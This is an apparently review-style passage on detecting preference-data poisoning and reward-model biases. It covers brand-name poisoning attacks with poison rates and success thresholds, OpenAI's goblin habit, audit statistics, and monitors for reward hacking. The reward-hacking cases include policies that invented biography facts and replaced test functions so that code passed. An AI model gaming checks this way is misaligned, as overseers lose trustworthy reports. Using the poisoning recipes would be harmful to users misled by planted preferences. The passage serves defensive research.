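*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) measured an extreme case of this in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers instead of preferences. After two passes through the poisoned data, ranking examples from highest to lowest loss gave AUROCs of 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000 on three datasets. On the last two, essentially every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one. Reversing the ranking would have found the poison almost perfectly. But the low-loss filter that Pathmanathan and colleagues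 tried on preference data worked on only one kind of poison, so a developer can't rely on reversing the ranking.

In the BadReward tests, reward-based detectors missed more than 90% of the poison at a 5% false positive rate, even though their reward model was trained only on clean pairs. A developer with a suspect dataset would not normally have a reward model trained only on clean data.

### Looking for a known bias

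Detection is easier when the developer knows what kind of bias to look for. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates how each training pair affects a reward model's loss on a small set of trusted comparisons. A pair is suspect if giving it slightly more weight would increase that loss. Because the method measures each pair's effect on the model, it can flag pairs that look ordinary.

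The researchers simulated biased annotators rather than attackers. They flipped 6.6% of the labels in one training set of 15,000 pairs from the helpful-harmless data to favour longer answers, and 4.2% in another to favour flattery. Their method detected the flipped labels better than Mahalanobis distance, a nearest-neighbour detector or GPT-4o did. When they applied it to the original dataset, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled.

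The trusted comparisons have to be relevant to the suspected bias. For length bias, Min and colleagues used 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was also short, and for flattery they used 171 comparisons with objective answers. Comparisons about length would probably not expose a preference for strawberries. The method therefore suits a developer who suspects a specific bias, such as favouritism towards one company, and can collect trusted labels on that subject.

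### Untested: disagreement between splits

The detectors that Pathmanathan et al. and Duan et al. tested all relied on statistics from a single model, as did the spectral and loss filters that Wu et al. used. None of the three groups tested disagreement between reward models trained on disjoint splits, so their results do not show that this method would fail. The way each attack works gives some idea of how well the method would detect it.

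Random splits would probably not expose the flipped labels in the safety data, because each of 20 splits would get four or five of the 90 flips and so have about the same proportion of them. Splitting by annotator might work if one or two people had supplied all the flips.

Splitting the data by annotator would help little against BadReward, because the annotators are honest and any of them could receive the altered images. The developer would have to split the data by who submitted the images. Reward models built on different encoders might also disagree about the altered images, since the attacker designs the alterations for a particular encoder.

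## A brand name that spreads over rounds of training

Poisoned data that gets past a filter still has to change the model's answers and earn reward for them, which gives a developer more chances to notice it. In 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues recorded this process round by round, using an attack that made a language model mention a brand or a cause. Their models are old now, but they published enough numbers to try both detection ideas on the same attack.

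### Planting a name and a tone

The attacker wants the model to mention a particular entity favourably or unfavourably. The team tried 24 attacks, one for each combination of six entities (Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell), two tones and two datasets.

PaLM 2 wrote the poisoned replies. It received a prompt and the winning reply from the dataset, with instructions to write something similar as a person who liked or disliked the entity. The team then built three kinds of preference pair:

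- The poisoned reply beats the reply that originally lost.
- The poisoned reply beats a reply that mentions the entity in the opposite tone.
- The reply that originally lost beats the one in the opposite tone.

They added 1,000, 500 and 500 of these to 43,835 pairs from the helpfulness part of the helpful-harmless data, a poison rate of 4.6%. The other dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, has about 349,000 pairs that its creators derived from votes on Reddit answers. There they added 2,000, 750 and 750, a rate of 1%. (Both rates compare the poison with the size of the original dataset.)

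The second and third kinds of pair control the tone. With only the first kind, 1,000 pairs made the helpfulness reward model prefer the poisoned reply to the original winner 99.6% of the time. But its preference for mentions in the wrong tone was almost as strong, so an attacker who wants any kind of publicity needs only half the pairs.

Training began by fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter policy, FLAN-T5 XXL, on preferred replies. These included the poisoned ones, which made up 2.3% of the helpfulness examples and 5.1% of the Reddit examples, so the policy had trained on poisoned data before any reward model was used. Three rounds of best-of-N training followed. In each round, the policy wrote 32 replies to every prompt and then trained on the one that a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored highest.

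### Normal accuracy, changed preferences

Poisoning barely changed the reward models' accuracy on clean comparisons. On the helpfulness data, accuracy was 71.8% with and without poison, and on Reddit it went from 72.6% to 72.7%.

Poisoning greatly changed the reward models' preferences about the entity, even on a comparison that the training data never contained. Averaged over entities and tones, the poisoned models preferred a poisoned reply to the original winner from the helpfulness data 87.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for a clean reward model.

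The models partly generalized beyond the poisoned name. When the team replaced each entity with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola or BP for Shell, the poisoned models still preferred the altered reply to the originally preferred one in 63.8% of cases on the helpfulness data and 75.4% on Reddit. A developer who noticed rising mentions of several soft drinks might therefore be seeing the effects of poison that targeted only one of them.

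Baumgärtner and colleagues argue that anomaly detectors would struggle with this poison because the poisoned replies closely resemble the preferred ones. They base this on similarity measures and did not run a detector. Some of the replies they print are absurd to a human reader, such as a pro-Pfizer reply that suggests the "Pfizer Vaccine" when asked for a major battle of the American Civil War. Every poisoned pair also contains the entity's name, so counting names in the helpfulness data would have turned up about 2,000 pairs mentioning Coca-Cola, mostly in unrelated conversations.

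### Counting the name

The team counted an attack as successful if mentions in the intended tone trended upward and reached at least 10% of prompts after three rounds. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In 11 of those, more than 95% of the selected answers named the entity by round three. One of the 11 was the negative attack on Planned Parenthood, where only 75% of the selected answers had the intended tone. PaLM 2 classified the tone, and its labels matched the researchers' on about 90% of the 480 answers they checked.

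The table shows how often the top-ranked reply named the entity, regardless of tone. The first column of figures gives this rate for the policy before any best-of-N training.

| Data and attack | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Coca-Cola, positive | 8.1% | 57.3% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Helpfulness, refugees, positive | 3.5% | 21.0% | 79.5% | 99.7% |
| Helpfulness, Antifa, negative | 2.2% | 9.3% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
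| Helpfulness, Coca-Cola, negative | 1.4% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 12.9% |
| Helpfulness, Pfizer, negative (failed) | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Reddit, Pfizer, positive | 30.6% | 96.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reddit, refugees, positive | 9.0% | 27.1% | 31.9% | 36.2% |
| Reddit, Coca-Cola, positive (failed) | 3.9% | 4.8% | 6.3% | 7.6% |

A monitor that counted mentions of Coca-Cola in answers to the 2,354 helpfulness test prompts would have found about 190 at the start of the positive attack and about 1,350 after one round. An ordinary improvement in helpfulness doesn't explain that increase. The negative attack would have been easier to miss, because mentions rose only from about 33 to 47 in the first round.

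How much of the effect a monitor detects depends on its baseline. On Reddit, Pfizer already appeared in 30.6% of the selected answers before the first round, and after the second round the count could not rise any further. A monitor that compared each round only with the one before would have shown a single jump and then no change. Comparing every round with a model that never trained on the suspect data would show the full effect. Baumgärtner and colleagues do not report how often each entity appears in such a model's answers, so the false positive rate of a counting rule is unknown.

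A developer would not usually know which name to count. Counting every word would produce many false alarms, because training also changes the length, format and common phrases of answers for reasons unrelated to poisoning. It would be more practical to count only the names of companies, people and groups, and to exclude answers to prompts about them.

The ranking of the 32 candidates is another clue. In the successful attacks, often only a few candidates from the starting policy named the entity, and the reward model ranked them at the top. If two of the 32 candidates name a brand, a random ranking would put both in the top two for an average of one prompt in 496. A developer who saw this on many unrelated prompts would have good reason to suspect the reward model before training the policy on any of its choices. The developer would still have to trace the preference to its origin.

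### Why a few mentions became thousands

Repeated selection compounds a small preference. Let g be the share of the policy's replies that name the brand, and w the share of comparisons in which the reward model prefers a reply with the brand to one without it. If scores vary in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the share g′ among the selected replies follows from:

g′/(1 − g′) = w/(1 − w) × g/(1 − g)

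The next policy trains on the selected replies, so its share should start near g′, and selection multiplies the odds again. This simplified model is not from the paper, but it fits some of the published counts well. In the negative Antifa attack on the helpfulness data, w was 82.8%, which multiplies the odds of a mention by 4.8 in every round. Calculated from the actual count in the previous round, the predictions are 10%, 33% and 66%. The actual figures were 9%, 29% and 59%.

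The formula predicts far too much growth on Reddit. The reward model for the positive Coca-Cola attack preferred poisoned replies 94% of the time. By the formula, that should have raised mentions from 3.9% to 39% in one round, but they only reached 4.8%. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that the reward model did not reliably rank mentions at the top in the weaker attacks. They suspect that the policy's own mentions differed too much from the replies in the poisoned data. A reward model that strongly prefers poisoned replies in test pairs can therefore do little harm in training.

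DPO has no rounds of selection to amplify a preference. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* ran one pass of DPO on helpful-harmless data in which 10% of the pairs encouraged a negative stance towards AI. The models learned the poisoned preference, but it carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. Counting the answers that express this stance would understate what the models had learned, so the developer would also need to check their implicit scores.

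### What the average reward hides

Baumgärtner and colleagues plot the distribution of reward-model scores for each entity and tone after each stage, but don't report averages. Averages would be of little use to a monitor, since they should also rise under a clean reward model.

Breaking the gain down by content is more informative. In the first round, the share of answers mentioning Coca-Cola rose from 8.1% to 57.3%. If answers naming the brand score 3 on average throughout, while other answers improve from 1.0 to 1.2, the overall average rises from 1.16 to 2.23. It would have reached only 1.35 if the share of mentions had stayed at 8.1%. More than four-fifths of the apparent progress in this example therefore comes from writing "Coca-Cola" more often.

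These scores are invented, but a developer could do the same calculation with real ones. In a clean run, a large share of the gain can also be tied to one feature, such as length or lists, as in the reward hacking that Eisenstein and colleagues found. A company name is harder to explain as a side effect of ordinary preferences.

### How much would two reward models disagree?

The percentages published by Baumgärtner and colleagues limit how often the clean and poisoned reward models could disagree, which they did not measure. If the clean model chooses the poisoned reply in 22.2% of pairs and the poisoned model does so in 87.8%, they must disagree on at least 65.6% of pairs. Disagreement is this low when the poisoned model chooses every poisoned reply that the clean one does. It can be as high as 90%, because both models must choose the poisoned reply in at least 10% of pairs.

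The same arithmetic works for pairs in which the poisoned reply is compared with the original losing reply. These pairs are the most common kind in the poisoned data and the kind a developer would be screening.

| Comparison | Clean model picks poison | Poisoned model picks poison | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, against the original winner | 22.2% | 87.8% | 65.6–90.0% |
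| Reddit, against the original winner | 64.7% | 89.8% | 25.1–45.5% |
| Helpfulness, against the original loser | 57.7% | 91.4% | 33.7–50.9% |
| Reddit, against the original loser | 79.9% | 94.7% | 14.8–25.4% |

Whether these figures are high depends on how often two reward models disagree about ordinary pairs. Two models that are each right 72% of the time, with independent errors, disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

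2 × 0.72 × 0.28 = 40%

Errors are rarely independent. If the correlation between them is φ, the expected disagreement falls from 40% to 40% × (1 − φ). Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation between language models judging the same preference pairs. It averaged 0.21 across their main panel of ten judges, which would reduce the expected disagreement to 32%. Among three leading models from different companies it was 0.56, which would give 18%. The closest match to a pair of reward models built the same way is probably a pair of trained judges that differed only in random seed. Their errors had a correlation of between 0.36 and 0.39, which would give about 25%.

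These figures come from judges that answered prompts, so the figures for reward models could differ. But some background disagreement is certain. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), ten reward models trained under identical conditions still differed in their margins between accepted and rejected responses, though less on reasoning questions.

When poisoned replies are compared with the original winner, the helpfulness result stands out under any of these assumptions, because the disagreement of at least 65.6% is well above even the 40% expected from independent errors. The Reddit minimum of 25.1% falls below 40% because the clean model already preferred most of the poisoned replies. Perhaps PaLM 2's rewrites read better than Reddit users' comments. Two clean models voting independently on these Reddit pairs would disagree on 46% of them, which is also the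 most that a clean and a poisoned model could disagree.

Disagreement works less well for finding poisoned pairs in the training data. On Reddit, a clean and a poisoned model can disagree on at most 25.4% of pairs that set a poisoned reply against the original loser. The original losers are weak replies, so both models often prefer the poisoned one, though for different reasons. If the models also disagree on 25% to 40% of ordinary pairs, a developer who deleted every disputed pair would remove about the same share of clean pairs as of these poisoned pairs, or a larger one.

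### The direction of the votes

The direction of the models' disagreements is a clearer signal than their number. Suppose the clean and the poisoned model vote independently on 1,000 Reddit pairs, each containing a poisoned reply and the original winner. Only the poisoned model would choose the poisoned reply in about 317 pairs, and only the clean model would in about 66. Two equally clean models would also disagree often, but their disagreements should split roughly evenly.

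Even in the hardest case in the table, Reddit pairs with an original loser, the same assumption gives a split of about 190 to 42. The assumption does not affect the gap between the two numbers, which comes from the difference between the models' percentages. A developer could therefore group the disputed pairs by the names they contain and look for a name that one model consistently favours. Both models should start from the same base model, because different base models have their own preferences.

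All of this assumes that one of the two models is clean, as Afrin and Shihab's argument about shared errors requires. Splitting the poisoned helpfulness data at random would not produce a clean model, because each half would contain about 1,000 poisoned pairs. When Baumgärtner and colleagues added only 1,000 poisoned pairs to the full set of clean pairs, the reward models still preferred the poisoned reply to the original winner in 86.2% of cases. Splitting by source would work better if the attacker controlled only one of the sources.

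### Letting a clean reward model choose

Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model in another role, to choose the best of the replies that the poisoned policies had written at each stage. This approximates an attack in which only the policy's fine-tuning data is poisoned.

At the start and after the first round, the clean model picked few replies that named the entity, even though such replies were available and the poisoned model preferred them. It began to choose them in large numbers only once most of the candidates named the entity, which left it few alternatives. If all 32 candidates mention Coca-Cola, for example, any reward model will select one that does.

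The test simulated only selection. The team did not train a policy on the clean model's choices, so the later candidates came from a policy that the poisoned reward model had already shaped. If the reward model had been clean from the start, mentions might never have reached a majority. The selection formula supports this for the helpfulness data, where the clean model's 22.2% preference would cut the odds of a mention to less than a third of their previous value in every round.

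The comparison could also help detect poisoning. A developer with a second reward model from a trusted source could have both models choose from the same candidates and compare how often each name appears in their choices. Different choices alone would mean little, since the clean reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues compared often disagreed too. A name that appears in half of one model's choices and almost none of the other's would be much harder to dismiss. The developer has to run this check early, because the gap closes once the policy names the entity in nearly every reply.

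As a defence, Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend taking the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the policy's fine-tuning data. If an attacker then poisons only the fine-tuning data, the reward model mostly won't favour the entity. If the attacker poisons only the reward model's data, the attack depends on the policy mentioning the entity unprompted, which may happen often for a famous brand and hardly ever for an obscure one.

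Every attack succeeded when more than 5.3% of answers at the start mentioned the entity in the intended tone, and they suggest that an attack on the reward model alone would probably need at least that rate. This looks optimistic for the defender, because six of the 18 successful attacks started below 5.3%. The negative Coca-Cola attack on the helpfulness data started at 0.8%, reached 11.2% after three rounds of selection, and was still growing when training stopped.

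## OpenAI's goblins and the reward that favoured them

In late 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers that had nothing to do with them. As OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains, much of the habit came from one of the company's training rewards, which unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures. The company had not been attacked, but the symptom was much like that of the brand-name attacks, in which one word spread as training went on.

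### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

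Goblin mentions jumped again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they came from. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could pick, "Nerdy", gave the model standing instructions to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension with humorous language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

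A ratio that large helps locate the cause, but it doesn't prove that a reward was responsible. The instructions also encouraged whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more than most. OpenAI suspected training because goblin mentions kept increasing from one model to the next.

OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was in training by then. Employees who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the instruction, which also bans mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the instruction appeared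 twice in a prompt OpenAI posted on GitHub earlier in the same week that it explained the episode.

### Comparing rewards with and without the word

To find out which of its reward signals might be responsible, OpenAI had Codex compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those that didn't. The company describes the audit only briefly, but the method amounts to three steps:

1. Take the outputs for one task and separate those that contain the word from those that don't.
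2. For each reward signal, subtract the typical score without the word from the typical score with it. The difference is the uplift.
3. Repeat this across datasets and look for a reward whose uplift is usually positive.

A fairy tale may earn a higher score than a tax calculation, and it will also contain more goblins. Comparing answers to the same request removes this difference between tasks.

The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest that fits this percentage is 21, with 16 positive. If the word had no effect and each dataset were equally likely to come up positive or negative, the chance of 16 or more positives would be 1.3%. That is fairly strong evidence against a single reward that was already under suspicion. But an audit of 50 harmless rewards would have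 about an even chance of finding at least one such result, and OpenAI doesn't say how many rewards it compared. With 42 datasets and the same percentage, the chance for a single reward would be about 0.05%.

The text doesn't give the size of the uplift either, and a dataset counts as positive whether the word adds a hundredth of a point or a whole point. It also doesn't give a false positive rate. To estimate one, OpenAI would have to run the same comparison on ordinary words, such as "gadget" or "wizard", and see how often a sound reward favours them in three-quarters of datasets. The audit found a plausible cause for a known problem, but nobody can yet say how well it would work as a detector.

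A reward for playfulness should give playful answers higher scores, and playful answers probably mention goblins more often. The reward might therefore favour answers containing "goblin" without responding to the word itself. Training could still spread the word in that case, but deleting it from an answer would not lower the answer's score.

A controlled version of the test appears in *Alignment Tampering* (2026). The researchers took 1,000 prompts from the helpful-harmless data that their reward model had not trained on, and had GPT-4.1-mini write two similar answers to each, one with the keyword "AI" and one without. The reward model gave the answers with the keyword an average score of 5.84, compared with 5.23 for the others, and preferred them in 76.9% of pairs. Four outside reward models gave the keyword answers lower average scores and more often preferred the version without it. This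 makes it unlikely that those answers were simply better. (The resemblance to OpenAI's 76.2% is a coincidence, since one figure counts pairs and the other counts datasets.)

The two designs work well together because outputs from the training run show which words the policy is being rewarded for using, and rewritten pairs can then test whether a given word itself earns the reward.

### Spread to other prompts and the next model

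OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but it found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The model uses the same weights with or without the instructions, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

A simple calculation shows why the growth might be proportional. If training adds a constant to the model's internal score for the word in every context, it multiplies the odds of a mention by the same factor everywhere. With a factor of ten, a rate of 1% under the Nerdy prompt becomes about 9%, while a rate of 0.01% elsewhere becomes 0.1%. Anyone monitoring only answers given without that prompt would have to notice about one extra mention per thousand answers.

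OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. Proportional growth fits that explanation, but a second reward that slightly favoured whimsical language could also have raised both rates. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would show whether that reward was the cause, but OpenAI reports no such run.

The habit could also spread to later models, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward favours playful answers and some of those mention goblins, the reused examples will mention them too, and the next model will start out mentioning goblins more often. OpenAI found many such examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found other overused creatures, including raccoons and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

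GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Removing a bad reward is therefore not enough once outputs it favoured have entered another model's training data. After a deliberate attack, a developer who deleted the poisoned preference pairs would likewise still have to find the answers that the poisoned reward had selected. Reused outputs could also end up in every part of a randomly split preference dataset.

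### People noticed before the metrics did

OpenAI contrasts the goblins with faults that show up as a sharp drop in an evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. The warnings in this case came from users who disliked the tone, a researcher who remembered a few odd words, and employees trying out a new model. OpenAI retired the personality about four months after the first count. If it had kept the scored outputs from GPT-5.1's training, it could have compared rewards as soon as it saw the 175% rise.

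The word was also unusually easy to find. The forum essay *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that people noticed the habit only because it was a single noun that a text search can find. On this view, most side effects of a reward will be shifts in formatting, how often a model uses a tool, or how confident it sounds. The essay also suggests that such leaks are much more common than the episodes people notice. That is plausible, but the evidence is necessarily thin.

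User complaints can expose a problem only if the behaviour bothers people. OpenAI has separately described using reasoning models to search real conversations for signs that an answer failed the user, including signs the user doesn't know they are giving. This method might have detected the overfamiliar tone, but it would probably miss a goblin reference or brand recommendation that the user liked.

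### Finding the word

OpenAI's audit started from words that people had supplied. An alternative is to search the whole vocabulary for words that a reward model favours, as Christian and colleagues did. But they scored each word as a complete answer, which might not reveal a reward for "goblin" inside a long explanation.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published a month before its goblin account, describes a way to turn a reward model into written criteria. A language model proposes a rubric, a second model uses it to judge pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning favours rubrics whose verdicts match the reward model's. For a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, the rubrics agreed with it on about 76% of new pairs. They showed that it favoured confident answers that accept the user's assumptions. Another reward model,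 trained on people's judgements of web pages, preferred a good-looking page with broken buttons.

These are broad tastes that affect many comparisons. The method learns one rubric per domain, and pairs decided by a preference for creature words could easily be among the 24% that the rubric gets wrong.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, focus on that unexplained part. Their system, Obj-Disco, uses a language model to propose objectives that describe how answers to the same prompts change across successive training checkpoints. It keeps the objective that best accounts for the reward, then repeats the search on the prompts where the explanation still fits worst. The objective must also follow a steady trend over training, and other models must be able to score it consistently from its description.

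In one test, the researchers trained a model with a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. Obj-Disco reported a misaligned objective, such as growing permissiveness about illegal acts, in 58.8% of 34 trials. Checking a fixed list of 15 objectives found one in 44.1%, and asking a model to explain a random sample of answers never found one. The intermediate checkpoints seemed to help, because the full method found the problem in three of four trials, while a version that saw only the first and last models found it in one of four. The main results don't include a false positive rate, which would show how often Obj-Disco reports misaligned objectives for a harmless reward.

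A language model can detect a habit that appears in most outputs by reading a batch of them. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), GPT-4o looked for repeated patterns and found that nearly all answers from one small model began with "Unfortunately", without being told which word to look for. Finding a rare habit takes a much larger sample. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six possible reward-model biases by examining 50 pairs of responses and testing its explanations on altered versions. If one response in 200 mentioned a goblin, there would be a 61% chance that none of those 100 responses did.

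Another approach is to search the preference data directly. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for features that separate preferred from rejected responses, and it recovered known biases involving length, formatting and apologetic refusals without being told what to look for. It would find a goblin bias only if the bias were present in the labels, but such a bias can also come from the reward model's instructions or base model.

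Some biases apply only to certain prompts. *Diff Mining* (2026) reprints 52 reward-model biases from an earlier auditing experiment, including preferences for colour words in Spanish answers and for an outdated way of naming classes in C. Both would be harder to detect in a comparison across all prompts. Repeating the audit for each language and subject would make them clearer, but testing 10,000 words on 50 kinds of prompt would mean half a million tests.

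### Testing thousands of words at once

A test with a 5% false positive rate will flag about 500 of 10,000 harmless words. The usual strict remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To limit the chance of any false alarm across 10,000 words to 5%, it sets a threshold of 0.000005 per word.

This would make the goblins hard to detect. If OpenAI had 21 datasets and counted only how many showed a positive uplift, a word would need a positive uplift in all 21 to pass, so 16 of 21 (76.2%) would fall far short. With 84 datasets, the same percentage would be enough. Using the size of each uplift as well as its sign would help, because counting positive datasets discards most of the information.

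Another remedy is to test fewer words. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses a language model to propose concepts that might sway another model's decisions, and applies the Bonferroni correction only to those. The proposing model sees the tasks but not the answers, so it would have had little reason to propose goblins. For reward audits, it would make more sense to pick candidate words from one half of the outputs and test them on the other half. Testing them on the same half would overstate their significance, because they were chosen for looking unusual there. Twenty candidates would bring the threshold back up to 0.0025.

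A developer may also be willing to accept a few false alarms. In a Google DeepMind paper, *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are wrong. When they let language models search for patterns in other models' behaviour without a correction, that rate was often between 40% and 95%. Retesting each finding on new outputs and applying a correction reduced the rate to around the 10% target, but also removed 36% of the true findings on average.

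Their correction uses e-values, which resemble winnings from a bet against the claim that a word has no effect. The bettor starts with one dollar and, if the claim is true, can expect to end with no more than that. The paper converts a p-value, p, into an e-value with the formula:

E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester fixes beforehand. With κ = 0.5, a batch of outputs with p = 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. Multiplying the e-values from six successive batches like this gives 15,625. In the basic procedure, a group of k words passes if each has an e-value of at least K/(αk), where K is the number of words tested and α is the permitted false discovery rate.

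For 1,000 words and a rate of 10%, a word that passes alone needs an e-value of 10,000, which takes six of those batches. Ten words that pass together need only 1,000 each, which takes five. The lower threshold helps with a family of tics such as goblins, gremlins and trolls, and the guarantee holds even though related words tend to rise together. DISCO, the paper's own method, recovers some of the lost findings by adjusting to the number of hypotheses it ends up testing. It assumes the model under test stays the same, so a developer would have to use it on a saved checkpoint or a finished reward model.

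Running an open-ended audit many times doesn't solve the problem. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an auditing model questioned chatbots that had a planted liking for owls or Fanta. In about a quarter of sessions, it reported a bias towards nuclear power, which nobody had planted. At that rate, ten independent sessions would have a 94% chance of producing the false report at least once. The researchers therefore measure how many sessions report the same preference, but a mistake that recurs in a quarter of sessions could still look like a weak bias. Auditing a clean model alongside the suspect one would help, since the nuclear-power finding appeared with both the owl and Fanta chatbots.

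No other large laboratory appears to have published a comparable account of tracing an accidental habit to a particular reward. The DeepMind paper tests how models behave but does not examine the rewards behind that behaviour. An earlier Anthropic experiment, which *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* summarizes, came closer, but its fault was planted. Researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models favour, and three of four teams uncovered this objective. Unplanned faults are unlikely to be confined to OpenAI. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, flattery, overconfidence and the styles of particular language models.

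## Watching rewards, outputs and activations during reinforcement learning

OpenAI found the reward behind its models' goblin habit by reviewing training outputs months after the habit appeared. A developer who records the right measurements could look for such faults during training. Researchers have treated misbehaving policies as anomalies since at least 2022, when Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt proposed a task in which a detector compares an unknown policy with a trusted one. Three studies from autumn 2026 give newer evidence on what training measurements reveal. All three concern reward hacking without an attacker, so they provide only indirect evidence about poisoning.

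### What a developer can log

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | A collapse or a sudden jump | Narrow gains, and hacks that look like progress |
| Separate parts of the reward | One goal improving at the expense of another | Anything that no part measures |
| Reward by kind of prompt | Gains confined to one subject or difficulty level | Subjects that nobody thought to separate |
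| Length and format of outputs | Padding, lists, stock phrases | New content in answers of the usual length |
| Distance from the starting model | Unusually large changes | Whether a change is good or bad |
| Internal activations | Misbehaviour of a kind the monitor has learned | Unfamiliar behaviour |

Averages can hide a narrow change in rewards, outputs or activations. Suppose poisoning raises the reward by two points on the 1% of prompts that concern soft drinks. The overall average rises by only 0.02, which is easy to miss amid the normal variation between batches. Logging rewards for soft-drink prompts separately would show the full two-point rise. But the developer would have to choose that category in advance, or search many categories and deal with the false alarms, as in the word-level audit of OpenAI's rewards.

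Distance from the starting model matters because a policy under strong optimisation pressure moves towards outputs that the reward model's training data barely covered. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the point where a high score stops tracking quality. But the usual measure of distance, the KL divergence, is also an average, so a large change on a few prompts barely affects it. If the policy learns to open every answer with a word that the starting model would have used once in 20,000 answers, the divergence rises by log 20,000, or about 9.9. If it does this on only one prompt in a thousand, the average rises by about 0.01.

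### A rising total and falling correctness

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks with flawed rewards. They used GRPO and ran each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

In one task, the policy writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. A language model extracts the factual claims, and another checks them against the person's Wikipedia page. The detail score is the number of claims divided by 15, capped at 1. The correctness score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. A third model rates the overall quality. The reward is flawed because it counts the detail score double.

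| Average score on test prompts | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| After training with equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| After training with detail counted double | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

With detail counted double, the policy learned to fill its biographies with invented dates, places and awards. Multiplying the average scores suggests that, roughly, a biography contained four or five claims before training, about one of them supported, and about 14 afterwards, one or two of them supported. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, since the checker used only the opening part of each Wikipedia page.

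The total reward nearly doubled, from 1.26 to 2.42, so it did not reveal the problem. With all three scores weighted equally, it still rose from 0.96 to 1.46. The scores of the policy trained without the flaw add up to only 1.40, so anyone comparing these totals would have chosen the policy that made things up.

The separate scores reveal the problem, because all three rose when the weights were equal, but correctness and quality fell when detail counted double. A rule that raises an alarm when one score falls as the total rises would have distinguished these two averages. The alarm could also go off in healthy runs, since ordinary training involves trade-offs too, but how often is unknown.

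This works only if some part of the reward measures what the policy is sacrificing. In the coding task of the same study, the policy could pass by replacing the function that ran the tests with its own version. It then received full marks on both parts of the reward, one for compiling and one for passing the tests. Wong and colleagues exposed the cheating by running the real tests separately. A reward model trained on preference pairs gives a single score with no parts to inspect, so a developer would have to add independent checks there too.

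### Probes and judges

Wong and colleagues also tested two kinds of monitor that had no access to the correct answers. One was a probe, a small classifier that classifies the policy's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The other was a judge, a larger language model given the policy's output and a general description of reward hacking.

The probes were trained on existing examples of deception, flattery or hallucination, then tested on answers from the three tasks. The medical task rewarded the policy for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis.

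| Task | What the probe had learned to detect | Detection rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Deception | 51% | 9.6% | 0.84 |
| Medical advice | Flattery | 18% | 10.4% | 0.65 |
| Biographies | Hallucination | 62% | 27.1% | 0.68 |

These probes would make poor alarms, partly because their thresholds transferred badly. A threshold that gave the coding probe a 10% false positive rate on its original kind of data gave a 39.7% rate on the coding task. A probe trained on examples of the actual coding hack did much better, with an AUROC of 0.98, but the team had to let three runs learn to hack before they could build it.

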